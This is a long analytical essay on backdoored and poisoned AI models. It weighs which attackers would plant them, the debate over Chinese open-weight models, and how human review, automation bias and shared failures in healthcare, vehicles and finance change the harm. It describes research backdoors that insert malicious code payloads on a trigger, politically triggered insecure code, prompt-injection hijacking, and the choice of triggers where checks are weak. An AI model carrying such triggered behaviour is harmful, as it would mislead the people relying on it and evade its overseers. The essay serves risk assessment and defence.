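For an attacker, a backdoor is a worse option than any of these. The attacker has to act before the developer finishes the model, or get control of an update. Researchers often skip this step in their experiments. Souly and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who can already change a fixed number of training examples at will. Someone who poisons a dataset may also wait a year to find out whether it worked and can't correct a mistake, while a thief with a stolen password finds out within minutes.

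The victim may also remove the backdoor by accident. Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents* reports that 50 to 100 examples teaching a model to ignore the trigger made a backdoor much weaker, and that 2,000 nearly removed it. This works only if the developer knows or guesses the trigger, but ordinary retraining on unrelated speech did almost as well against the voice backdoor in Whisper. If a vendor retrains its model every year and each retraining has an even chance of removing the backdoor, the chance that it is still there after five years is $0.5^5$, or about 3%.

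### What ransomware can't do

Ransomware attackers have to reveal the attack, because a victim who doesn't know about it won't pay. The effect of a backdoor can pass for an ordinary error, and even someone who finds the hidden behaviour may be unable to show that anybody intended it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) notes that benign failures can also produce a model that seems normal in most cases and changes under specific conditions. A vendor whose model favoured its own product could therefore blame the training data. This deniability is valuable to an attacker who wants to keep the victim's business, but of little use to a thief who empties an account and disappears.

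A backdoor can also be very selective. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher fine-tuned five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) to add a malicious payload to their code only when a user asked for changes to the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. All their kernel edits contained the payload, and the models behaved normally on every other task the researcher tried. An intruder with stolen credentials can also choose targets, but only while they have access to the network.

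The ability to delay an attack is a less certain advantage. Hershkovitz argues that dormant poisoning lets an adversary prepare an effect before a crisis and leaves defenders unsure whether a model is clean. But the longer the attacker waits, the more often the victim retrains the model, which can remove the backdoor. The attacker can plant it again in every new version, but that requires lasting access to the supplier. Other attacks can also reach many victims through one supplier. The gang that attacked Change Healthcare used ransomware to disrupt pharmacies and clinics across the country. A widely used backdoored model also gives more people a chance to find the trigger by accident.

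Hershkovitz also disputes the sceptics' point about access. He thinks the barrier to entry is often lower than for conventional cyber operations, because leaving corrupted material where future systems will collect it may be enough. That is reasonable for an attacker who doesn't care which model trains on the material, but someone who wants one bank's fraud detector to approve one kind of payment can't rely on editing public web pages.

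### Ten examples, an hour and under $100

The tampering itself can be quick and inexpensive. Katie Paxton-Fear's July 2026 experiment with ten poisoned examples took about an hour and cost under $100. According to Digital Trends, she first tried to make a downloadable model swap JavaScript coding conventions even when told not to. That worked easily, so she moved on to making it write insecure code. She found larger models even easier to compromise, although *PoisonForge* found no consistent relationship with size.

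Digital Trends mentions no trigger. If there was none, this was closer to untriggered poisoning than to a true backdoor, and anyone who checked a few samples of the model's code might find the flaw. The AISLE experiment suggests that adding a trigger isn't much of an obstacle. Getting a worthwhile victim to use the model is a much bigger one, and Paxton-Fear's costs don't include it. The attacker's expected gain is roughly

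$$a \times s \times f \times G - C$$

where $a$ is the chance that such a victim adopts the model, $s$ the chance that the backdoor survives later training, $f$ the chance that the trigger works and nobody stops the result, $G$ the gain if everything succeeds, and $C$ the cost of tampering. Take some invented values: $a$ = 2%, $s$ and $f$ = 50% each, and $G$ = \$1 million. The expected gain is then \$5,000 minus the cost. Making the tampering free would add at most \$100, whereas doubling the chance of adoption would add \$5,000.

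Low cost helps an attacker who doesn't care who the victim is. For less than $5,000, the attacker could upload fifty tampered models under different names and wait for people to download them. Somebody used a similar approach to spread ordinary malware through the fake Privacy Filter.

It is harder for an attacker to get a chosen organisation to adopt a backdoored model. A hospital usually buys a finished product, so the attacker would have to fool the company that built it. A carmaker can't replace its lane detector with a downloaded language model. Large banks normally have a separate team examine a model before staff rely on it. The easiest way into all three may be a programmer's coding assistant, because the people who choose it may not think of it as part of a medical device, a car or a payment system. The cloud company that supplies the assistant's model may not have checked it. Just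 Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* quotes Microsoft's documentation on models the company doesn't sell directly, which "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".

### Five kinds of attacker

| Attacker | Access to the model | Motive | Patience | Easier alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider seeking pay | Has it already | A bonus, or money from someone outside | Months or years | Stealing data or falsifying results |
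| Vendor seeking sales | Complete and lawful | Steady revenue | Years | Hidden rules in ordinary software |
| Fraudster | Little, beyond making payments or applications | Quick theft | Days or weeks | Stolen credentials, scams and bribery |
| Extortionist | Has to break in | One large payment | Weeks | Ransomware |
| State preparing for a conflict | Can hack, recruit or compel a supplier | Disruption at a chosen moment | Years | Lasting access to ordinary networks |

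The argument that attackers would choose something easier than a backdoor is strongest for fraudsters and extortionists. It is much weaker for insiders and vendors, who don't need to break in and couldn't use ransomware to get what they want, such as a bonus for better forecasts. Their realistic alternative to a backdoor is to hide the behaviour in ordinary code, as Volkswagen did. Ordinary code is simpler to write and works more reliably, but an investigator can read it, so a vendor that already sells a learned model might prefer to hide the behaviour in the model's weights.

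An extortionist would have trouble using a backdoor to collect a ransom. To make the threat believable, they would have to demonstrate the trigger, and the victim could then switch the model off or go back to an older version. A ransomware victim without good backups can't recover so easily. A bluff might work better, because nobody can reliably prove that a large model is clean. Falsely claiming to have planted a backdoor would cost even less than Paxton-Fear's experiment.

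States have the patience to prepare attacks years in advance, and some have already done so. In February 2024, US agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese state, had positioned itself to disrupt American infrastructure, including transport, and had kept access to some networks for at least five years. The group used valid accounts and tools already installed on the machines. Preparing for a conflict is therefore a realistic motive for planting a backdoor, but the case also shows that a state can prepare without tampering with any model.

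### Chinese models in American companies

The supplier of a popular model already has users whom a backdoor could affect, which is why the debate about Chinese open-weight models matters here. On 20 November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees, published a report on the subject after a seven-month investigation. Its 12 recommendations include barring these models from federal systems and contract work and removing them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*.

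There is good evidence of dependence on Chinese open-weight models. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) cites the report's data from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to different models. In August 2026, 60% of its American traffic, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. The traffic figure leaves out companies that run downloaded models on their own machines. It may also overstate use in the wider economy, because OpenRouter's customers shop around for models.

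None of the three companies the committees studied in detail is a hospital, a carmaker or a bank. Airbnb uses Alibaba models in customer support, and DoorDash has deployed several families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own model on Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor is probably the most relevant case, because a bank's programmers could choose an American product and still use a model with Chinese origins. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* reports that Anysphere told the committees it would explore phasing these models out because of "geopolitical risk". That concern is about the supplier and does not indicate a fault in the model.

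The evidence of planted backdoors is much thinner. Uren calls the House report "a bit handwavy" about specific risks. The report warns that ordinary security tests might miss a problem, but Uren points out that this is probably true of any AI system. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* says that calls for restrictions typically cite security threats "with little to no supporting evidence". In its April letter to Airbnb, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) pointed out that Chinese law requires companies to give the public security authorities technical support on request. This shows how the state could get a backdoor planted, but not that it has.

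The finding that looks most like a backdoor comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The security company gave 50 coding tasks to the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, varied the description of the customer in 121 ways, and ran each combination five times. Serious vulnerabilities appeared in 19% of the answers when there was no special description, and in 27.2% when the customer was described as an industrial control system based in Tibet.

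That is 68 vulnerable answers out of 250, compared with about 48 at the normal rate. If the answers are independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3% of the time, so 120 comparisons with the baseline should produce three or four such gaps. But CrowdStrike reports significant effects for several terms, including Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet, and effects due to chance wouldn't cluster around subjects that Beijing considers sensitive.

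CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. It prefers the explanation that training the model to follow the party line also taught it to associate these groups with bad things, which then affected its code. In *DeepSeek May Intentionally Produce Malicious Code Due to Chinese Political Bias* (2025), FDD treats the same study as a possible sign of intent. The size of the effect fits the accidental explanation better. AISLE's deliberate backdoor worked every time, whereas most of DeepSeek's code for the Tibetan customer had no serious vulnerability. A saboteur might choose a weak effect to avoid suspicion, but would then have to find out which customers had received the flawed code.

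The effect may not be real. A researcher writing as gersonkroiz tried several versions of the experiment in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code* and couldn't reproduce it. In one version, the grading method rated 85% of the model's code as vulnerable even without trigger words, which left little room for trigger words to raise the rate. The researcher also warns that CrowdStrike left out many details of its design and that the replication team had no security background. Because of these limitations, the failed attempt weakens CrowdStrike's result but doesn't refute it.

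Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) compared four Chinese models with one American model, Claude Opus 4.6, in more than 2,800 trials. The table shows how each model's vulnerability score changed when the request for an internal administration tool came from a US government agency instead of an unnamed customer.

| Model | Change in vulnerability score |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% |
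| MiniMax M2.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | +5% for one and +20% for the other |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | No change |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% |

Qwen's result deserves a follow-up, but nationality doesn't explain the pattern well. Kimi had the lowest vulnerability score of the five models, lower than Claude's, and one American model can't represent all American models. Booz Allen says it saw no models inserting backdoors and has no proof that the flaws are intentional, yet it recommends a ban in government and critical infrastructure. Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* points out that Booz Allen also sells AI evaluation services.

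In official tests, Chinese models have varied in how well they resist hijacking. In 2025 NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, found that agents based on DeepSeek's models were far more susceptible to hijacking by prompt injection than those based on leading American models. Any criminal can exploit that weakness. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested a newer Chinese model, run on the centre's own servers, with attacks delivered through emails, calendar events and documents. None of the 31 publicly available attacks succeeded, though the model resisted custom attacks less well than closed American models did. Good resistance to hijacking doesn't rule out a backdoor, and the assessment, which also covered capabilities and safeguards, didn't test for planted backdoors.

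Buying an American model wouldn't rule out Chinese influence on its training data. Osmonbekov (2026) reports on a study in *Nature* that found evidence of Chinese state-controlled media in AI training data. Researchers also found that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave more Beijing-friendly answers in Chinese than in English. If state media can get into an American company's training data, deliberately poisoned text probably can too.

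Running a Chinese model on American hardware stops data from flowing to China, and Just Security notes that it also prevents Beijing from manipulating the model through an online connection. But anything already in the weights comes with the download. DoorDash told the committees that it treats the models' outputs as untrusted and checks model files against cryptographic fingerprints. Those fingerprints wouldn't expose a backdoor planted by the original developer.

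An open release is also a risky place for a supplier to hide a backdoor. Once thousands of people have copies, the supplier can't withdraw the evidence, and researchers can examine it for years. A single confirmed backdoor could destroy the supplier's business abroad. A state that wanted to use a supplier would probably do better with a product the supplier still controls.

### Software in connected cars

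A connected car is such a product because its manufacturer can send it new software after the sale. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule against certain connected-vehicle technology from companies subject to Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. As issued, it applies to software for connectivity and automated driving from model year 2027.

The rule depends on who could compel the supplier, so the department doesn't have to find anything wrong with the software. Just Security compares it with the 2024 ban on the Russian company Kaspersky's antivirus software, which the department considered an unacceptable risk no matter how well it worked. This is a reasonable basis for a precaution, especially when replacing the software later would be expensive, but the rule isn't evidence that anyone has planted a backdoor in a car.

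In the best-known real example, Oslo's public transport operator, Ruter, reported in November 2025 that the Chinese manufacturer Yutong could remotely update the software on some of Ruter's electric buses, and could in theory use this access to stop them. A state with this access wouldn't need a backdoor in a model, because it could stop a bus with an ordinary update.

The rule does not block every route for an attacker. Its provisions on automated driving cover only systems that can perform the whole driving task, which excludes lane keeping that a driver has to supervise. An American supplier could also comply with the rule and still train its lane detector on poisoned images.

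### Which attackers, in which sectors?

The pairs below are ranked by how likely somebody is to try a backdoor, not by how much damage it would do. Because there are no confirmed cases, the ranking is a judgement based on motives, access and analogies. The split between the first three pairs and the rest is easier to defend than the order within either group.

1. **A vendor in healthcare.** The vendor controls the model and can profit from a small change in what doctors prescribe or order. No other attack on this list would bring in the same steady income, and Practice Fusion has admitted to taking a drug company's money for a similar purpose.
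2. **An insider in finance.** Staff can change models that directly affect money, and their pay may depend on the results. Two Sigma's losses show how expensive undisclosed changes can be. This pair ranks second because many insiders could get what they want without a trigger.
3. **A vendor in the car industry.** Manufacturers know the official tests in advance and can gain from passing them or from steering repairs to their own workshops. Volkswagen did the first with ordinary code, and Newag allegedly did the second. Ordinary code would often still be the simpler choice.
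4. **A fraudster or money launderer in finance.** Their own payments can end up in a bank's training data, so they may not need to break in. A launderer has more reason than a thief to spend months on this. Most thieves would do better with a stolen password.
5. **A state and vehicles.** A state could value disruption at a chosen moment enough to wait years for it, and might be able to compel a manufacturer to help. But a manufacturer that can update a car has no need to hide anything in a neural network until it wants the failure to look accidental.
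6. **A state and hospitals or banks, through a shared language model.** Chinese models are already popular with American companies. However, the state couldn't be sure which systems would use the model or how much authority they would give it, and ordinary network access offers more control.
7. **An extortionist in any sector.** Ransomware pays sooner, and demonstrating a backdoor helps the victim to remove it. A false claim to have planted one is more plausible than a real attack.

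## Why is the same backdoor minor in one deployment and grave in another?

The harm a backdoor does depends mostly on what people have connected the model to. If the speech model that added payment requests to Judi Dench's words were captioning lectures, viewers would see an odd sentence and carry on. When Krčo and colleagues passed its transcripts to AI agents in a simulated bank, the agents often paid. A rough estimate helps to separate the model's contribution from that of the deployment:

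$$\text{harm} = N \times t \times s \times m \times h$$

$N$ is the number of cases in which the attacker's chosen error would matter, such as patients with cancer, cars on a certain road or fraudulent payments. $t$ is the share of these cases that carry the trigger, and $s$ is the attack success rate. $m$ is the chance that no later check, by a person or another program, catches the error. $h$ is the average harm from each error that gets through, measured in a unit such as deaths or dollars.

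Laboratory experiments mostly measure $s$, and they tend to overestimate it. The DBALD attack on lane detectors, for example, did much worse on photographs of real cones than on a public dataset of motorway pictures. The attacker influences $t$ by choosing the trigger, since a rare trigger is harder to discover but reaches fewer victims. Whoever deploys the model largely determines the other three factors by deciding how many cases it handles, who looks at its output and what happens next. A hospital can therefore reduce the harm from a backdoor it has never found. It can also multiply that harm by dropping a check, even if nobody changes the model.

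### Three illustrative estimates

The numbers in this table are illustrative and don't describe any real hospital, fleet or bank.

| Deployment | Cases | Share with trigger | Attack success | Chance that nothing catches the error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer screening, with a reader | 600 cancers a year | 5% | 90% | 20% | About 5 missed cancers a year |
| Cancer screening, no reader | 600 cancers a year | 5% | 90% | 100% | 27 missed cancers a year |
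| Cars, roadside trigger | 40 cars passing | 100% | 60% | 10% | 2.4 dangerous events |
| Cars, date trigger | 3,000 cars in the fleet | 100% | 60% | 10% | 180 dangerous events |
| Payments | 200 frauds a day of \$2,000 | 100% | 95% | 100% | \$380,000 lost a day |

In the screening example, the trigger is a marker that one type of scanner prints on its images. Thirty of the 600 patients with cancer are scanned on that type, and the model wrongly clears 27 of them. If a radiologist also reads every scan and catches 80% of these errors, about five patients go home with a missed cancer, compared with all 27 if the programme lets the model clear patients by itself. A missed cancer doesn't always lead to death, because some tumours grow slowly and some patients return with symptoms while treatment can still work, so $h$ would need its own estimate.

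For the cars, the backdoor makes the lane detector report a false lane in 60% of encounters with the trigger. The other safeguards (tracking, maps, emergency braking and perhaps a driver) fail to correct the error one time in ten, so each exposed car has a 6% chance of a dangerous event. A roadside trigger reaches 40 cars before somebody removes it, while a trigger based on the date reaches every car in the fleet, provided the backdoored model receives the date as an input. The date trigger is 75 times as harmful only because it reaches 75 times as many cars.

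The loss in the payment example is a daily rate, so the total depends on how long the fraud continues. The bank has lost \$3.8 million after ten days and \$34.2 million after 90 days, less whatever it recovers.

All these figures include errors that a clean model would also have made. Replacing $s$ with $s - e$, where $e$ is the clean model's error rate on the same cases, gives an estimate of the harm the backdoor adds. If the clean fraud detector misses 30% of such frauds, 60 of the 200 would have succeeded anyway, and the backdoor adds 130 a day, worth \$260,000. In the screening example, an $e$ of 10% reduces the number of wrongly cleared patients attributable to the backdoor from 27 to 24.

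### Where multiplying misleads

Multiplying averages works only if the factors don't vary together. Suppose the scanner that triggers the backdoor is in a mobile unit that sends its images straight to the model, while radiologists read every scan at the main hospital. Radiologists may still catch about 80% of errors across the whole programme, but they never see the scans with the trigger, so 27 cancers are missed instead of five. An attacker who knows where the checks are weak can choose a trigger that is common there.

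The estimate is most misleading for common-mode failure, in which many systems fail together because they share a model, software or a condition. If the safeguards in the car fleet fail independently from one car to the next, the number of dangerous events will nearly always be between about 155 and 205, close to the estimate of 180. But the cars run the same software and may all be driving in the same rain. At the opposite extreme, the safeguards work in every car on nine nights out of ten and in none on the tenth, so an attack causes 1,800 dangerous events on the tenth night and none on the others. The average is still 180, but emergency services that could handle 180 crashes in a night might not be able to handle 1,800.

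Simultaneous errors can also weaken the checks. A pharmacist who would question one strange prescription in an hour can't investigate 500, so $m$ increases with the number of errors that arrive together. The harm per error can increase too. One robotaxi stopped in a traffic lane delays the cars behind it, whereas a hundred can block ambulances.

However, people notice a burst of failures and stop it, while a slow trickle may continue for years. If a careful reader limits a backdoor to about five missed cancers a year, it would cause more misses in six years than the unchecked one would cause in a single year before somebody found it. $N$ should therefore include all cases until somebody switches the model off, and that date is usually the hardest part of the estimate to predict.

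### How often does a reader catch the error?

The estimate for screening depends heavily on the assumption that a radiologist catches 80% of the model's errors. Radiologists could catch far fewer because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, treats a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues as the clearest test. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column below applies the radiologists' error rates to the 27 wrongly cleared patients in the screening example.

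| Radiologists | Correct ratings with right advice | Correct ratings with wrong advice | Missed cancers out of 27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 22 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 20 |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 15 |

A wrong rating doesn't always mean a missed cancer, so the last column is probably too high. The radiologists also knew that no patient depended on their answers. But the experiment may understate the danger in one respect. Advice that is wrong 12 times in 40 gives an attentive radiologist good reason to be suspicious, while a backdoored model would be wrong much less often, after months of reliable advice.

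Two smaller studies found that experience protects readers better than this. Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026), in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, gave 20 radiology residents written descriptions of 15 invented breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. Residents early in their training chose the correct next step for 92% of the cancers when the estimate was right and 48% when it was wrong. For advanced residents, the figures were 88% and 96%. Each percentage is based on only 25 decisions, and the residents saw no images.

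The other study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, concerned false alarms. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 63.3% of scans unremarkable when working alone but only 23.3% when they saw the AI's mark. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable both with and without the AI. If experience matters this much, a hospital that uses AI to let junior staff read more scans also weakens its protection against the AI's mistakes.

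Teaching doctors about AI doesn't remove their bias toward accepting its advice. In 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate a model's answers critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six recommendations. The first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the group with unaltered advice and 76.1% in the group that received the errors. Since only half of the second group's recommendations were flawed, the drop in those cases was probably about twice the difference between these averages.

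Asking the model to explain its answer might help a doctor spot a mistake, depending on the format of the answer. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, showed 20 published cases to 101 US radiologists, most of whom also received GPT-4's answers, including its natural errors. When GPT-4 offered a single wrong diagnosis, radiologists gave the same answer in 25% to 31% of cases. The figure was 30% with step-by-step reasoning, but when GPT-4 ranked five possibilities, radiologists gave its wrong top answer in 63% to 80% of cases. The group shown step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate overall, 12.2 percentage points ahead of radiologists without AI.

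Nobody had tampered with GPT-4 in that experiment, and its flawed reasoning may have helped radiologists notice its errors. An attacker could train a model to produce a persuasive justification for a wrong answer. Yang, Jin and colleagues poisoned medical models that then produced similar justifications for harmful advice. Explanations may therefore help much less against a backdoor.

Doctors and models find the same cases difficult, which explains some of the agreement in these studies without any deference. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) measured this overlap in 260 spoken consultations between thirteen Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. An AI assistant showed the doctors its suggestions in some consultations and generated them out of sight in the others. When its main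 suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same diagnosis in 55.8% of cases, and doctors who did not see it gave that diagnosis in 38.8%, a gap that could be due to chance. A backdoor's errors would often fall on easy cases, where few doctors would make the same mistake by themselves, so a doctor who forms an independent opinion has a better chance of catching them.

Evidence from real care is more reassuring than the mammography experiment. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no detectable difference between clinical notes written by doctors with and without the chatbot's help, which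 suggests that the doctors who had it weren't simply copying it. But the researchers hadn't planted any errors for the doctors to catch.

If readers accept a quarter of the wrong clearances, the screening programme misses about seven cancers a year, close to the original estimate of five. If they accept them at the rates found in the mammography experiment, it misses 15 to 22. Even the worst result is slightly better than having no reader.

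A second model might strengthen the human check. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* randomised 72 doctors, who could all consult ChatGPT-5.1's advice on six cases, with serious errors planted in the advice for three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmarks and a traffic light for each recommendation, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Such ratings seem well suited to catching backdoors, because other developers' models are unlikely to respond to the same trigger unless they learned from the same poisoned data.

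### Medical AI without a clinician's review

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, software that checks photographs of diabetic patients' retinas for eye disease and gives a result without a clinician interpreting the picture. A patient with a negative result normally has another test in a year, so if a backdoor produced that result, there might be no further check until then.

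Utah has begun to allow AI this independence in renewing prescriptions. In its programme with the company Doctronic, a chatbot confirms that a patient has a valid prescription, asks about symptoms and side effects, and can send a renewal to a pharmacy. When the programme became public in January, *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, described it as working without physician involvement. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the system would act alone.

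Doctors have stayed involved longer than the early coverage suggested. KSL's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* reports that they were still reviewing every order in July, though the company expected full automation soon. Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reports that in October a doctor still had to approve each renewal before it reached the pharmacy. The system had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. Without review, the system would therefore have renewed about 6.5% of all requests against a doctor's judgement. Origo doesn't say how many of those renewals would have harmed anyone.

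The programme's limits reduce $h$. It covers 190 common medicines and excludes painkillers, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. The system can't start a new treatment or change a dose, so a backdoor could do little more than continue a medicine that the patient should have stopped. That can still be dangerous. In March, 11 members of the state's medical licensing board asked officials to halt the programme because of possible side effects and drug interactions. The early reviews might also miss a rare trigger. If the trigger appears in one request in 1,000, there is a 78% chance that none of the first 250 requests contains it.

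Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots that Utah approved in October. Nolla Health's app will prescribe certain acne treatments, August AI's system will renew existing prescriptions, and Expect Fitness's system will write exercise plans for pelvic-floor problems. At first, clinicians will approve the output before patients receive it, but in later phases they may review prescriptions only after they are issued. The companies need written permission before they reduce supervision. None of the pilots had started when *L'Utah va devenir le premier État à autoriser l'IA* (2026) reported the approvals.

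A review after the fact can prevent repeated errors but not the first one, so it limits $N$ rather than $m$. That may be enough for an acne cream, but it is much less adequate for a medicine that can cause serious harm within days.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

In automated trading, a review even a few minutes later can come too late. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than \$460 million after faulty software sent a flood of orders to the stock market. This was an accident with ordinary code, but it shows how fast a dormant fault can do damage once activated.

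The SEC (2013) traced the fault to 2005, when Knight moved a section of code in its order router, the program that sends customers' orders to the market. The move broke a function that the firm no longer meant to use but had left in place. In late July 2012 Knight installed new code incorrectly while preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme. When the market opened on 1 August, orders eligible for that programme activated the broken function, which could not detect when the router had already filled an order, so the router kept sending more. In 45 minutes it sent over 4 million orders to fill 212 customer orders, and traded more than 397 million shares.

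The harm estimate would have been far too low here. It would have counted 212 cases, each with the modest loss that one bad order can cause, but the router sent about 19,000 orders for every customer order. Knight lost about \$10 million a minute on average, which equals the \$380,000 from the payment example roughly every two seconds.

Staff had a chance to prevent the accident, because an internal system sent 97 emails before the market opened that mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them that day. The firm also had no adequate control that compared the orders leaving the router with those coming in. Such a control works regardless of why the orders differ, so it would work just as well against a backdoor in a trading model. The SEC had adopted its rule requiring firms to control these risks in 2010, two years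 before the accident, so a bank or fund can't assume that its limits work just because a regulation requires them. Knight paid a \$12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

### Robotaxis that stopped together

Robotaxi fleets have already had failures in which many cars failed for the same reason, all apparently accidental. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about a third of San Francisco, and Waymo's driverless cars stalled at junctions where the traffic lights were out. Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that the company suspended its service until the next day.

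The cars could treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car sometimes asks remote staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. So many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in streets that were already congested. In an invented example, staff can answer 60 requests a minute and the cars normally send 30. If a blackout raises the number to 100, the queue grows by 40 a minute. After half an hour, 1,200 requests are waiting and each new one takes 20 minutes to answer. In response to the outage, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, called for rules that guarantee backup remote staff in a catastrophic failure.

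The stall in Wuhan on 31 March 2026 was more dangerous because some cars stopped on fast roads. More than 100 robotaxis operated by the Chinese company Baidu stopped, and police blamed a "system malfunction", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026). Some passengers were afraid to get out because their car was in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. Police reported no injuries. iFeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) also reports several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck for almost two hours.

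iFeng attributes the stall to a loss of contact with Baidu's cloud system, which made the cars carry out their "minimum risk" response and stop where they were. This is plausible but unconfirmed. Baidu had still not disclosed the cause by early September, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026).

In both cities, engineers had designed a cautious response for a car in trouble, and that response caused disruption when many cars used it at once. A backdoor could exploit this by making many cars request help or stop, without producing any dangerous steering commands. Most of a car's safeguards would allow either action.

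One remedy is to make each car less dependent on outside help. A Chinese national standard, in near-final draft in June, would require a self-driving system to choose a reasonable response on its own when communication fails. This should prevent a repeat of the Wuhan incident if lost contact was the cause. However, it could make a backdoor in the car's own model more dangerous, because a remote operator might have noticed that the car was about to do something strange.

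A city can also limit the damage by having several operators. Baidu's rivals Pony AI and WeRide kept running normally elsewhere in China, according to The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, although the authorities stopped issuing new licences to the whole industry. Separate fleets can still share a street, a power supply or a supplier of camera software, though some shared conditions have only a local effect. On 4 July 2026, crowds and road closures after a fireworks display trapped around a dozen Waymo cars in San Francisco, some until their batteries ran out, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*.

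### Reversing the harm and paying for it

The sectors also differ in what happens after an error gets through.

| | Can anyone reverse the harm? | Time to discovery | Who bears the loss first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | A false alarm, usually; a late diagnosis, often not | Months or years for missed disease | The patient |
| Vehicles | A stalled fleet, within hours; a serious injury, no | Seconds for the event, perhaps months for the cause | Passengers and other road users |
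| Finance | Often, if the firm can recover or repay the money | Minutes for runaway trading, months or years for small distortions | The firm, its clients or refused applicants |

Money is easier to restore than health. Two Sigma repaid its clients' losses, and Binance froze or intercepted nearly half of what thieves took from it. A hospital that discovers its backdoor can recall the 27 patients and scan them again, which will save some of them, but it can't undo months of tumour growth. But reversibility varies as much within a sector as between sectors. An unnecessary scan does less lasting harm than an unreimbursed fraud that takes a pensioner's savings.

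A visible failure doesn't necessarily lead investigators to its cause. Wuhan's police received calls about stopped cars on the evening of the stall, but five months later the public was still waiting for an explanation. In screening, even the effect may go unnoticed. If a programme normally misses about 60 cancers a year, chance alone would move that number by about eight in a typical year, so five extra misses wouldn't stand out. Twenty-seven probably would, but only after the patients had developed symptoms and somebody had compared the totals. By reducing the number of extra misses, the human reader therefore also makes the backdoor harder to detect from the results.

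The organisation best placed to find a backdoor isn't always the one it harms. Knight lost its own money, so it had a strong reason to stop the router quickly. Practice Fusion profited from its sponsored alerts while patients bore the harm. Robotaxi operators fall between these two cases. In Wuhan, passengers and other drivers faced the immediate danger, but Baidu also lost its service there for about four months. Chinese regulators did not resume approving new robotaxis until July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*).

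Liability can shift some of the loss to a party able to investigate. Doctronic's malpractice insurance holds its AI to the same standard as a physician, so an unusual run of injuries would cost the insurer money and give it a reason to investigate. A bank that has to reimburse fraud victims has a similar incentive to examine a detector that keeps missing the same kind of payment. A lender whose model wrongly refuses a certain group of applicants has much less reason to investigate, so a backdoor could go undetected much longer.

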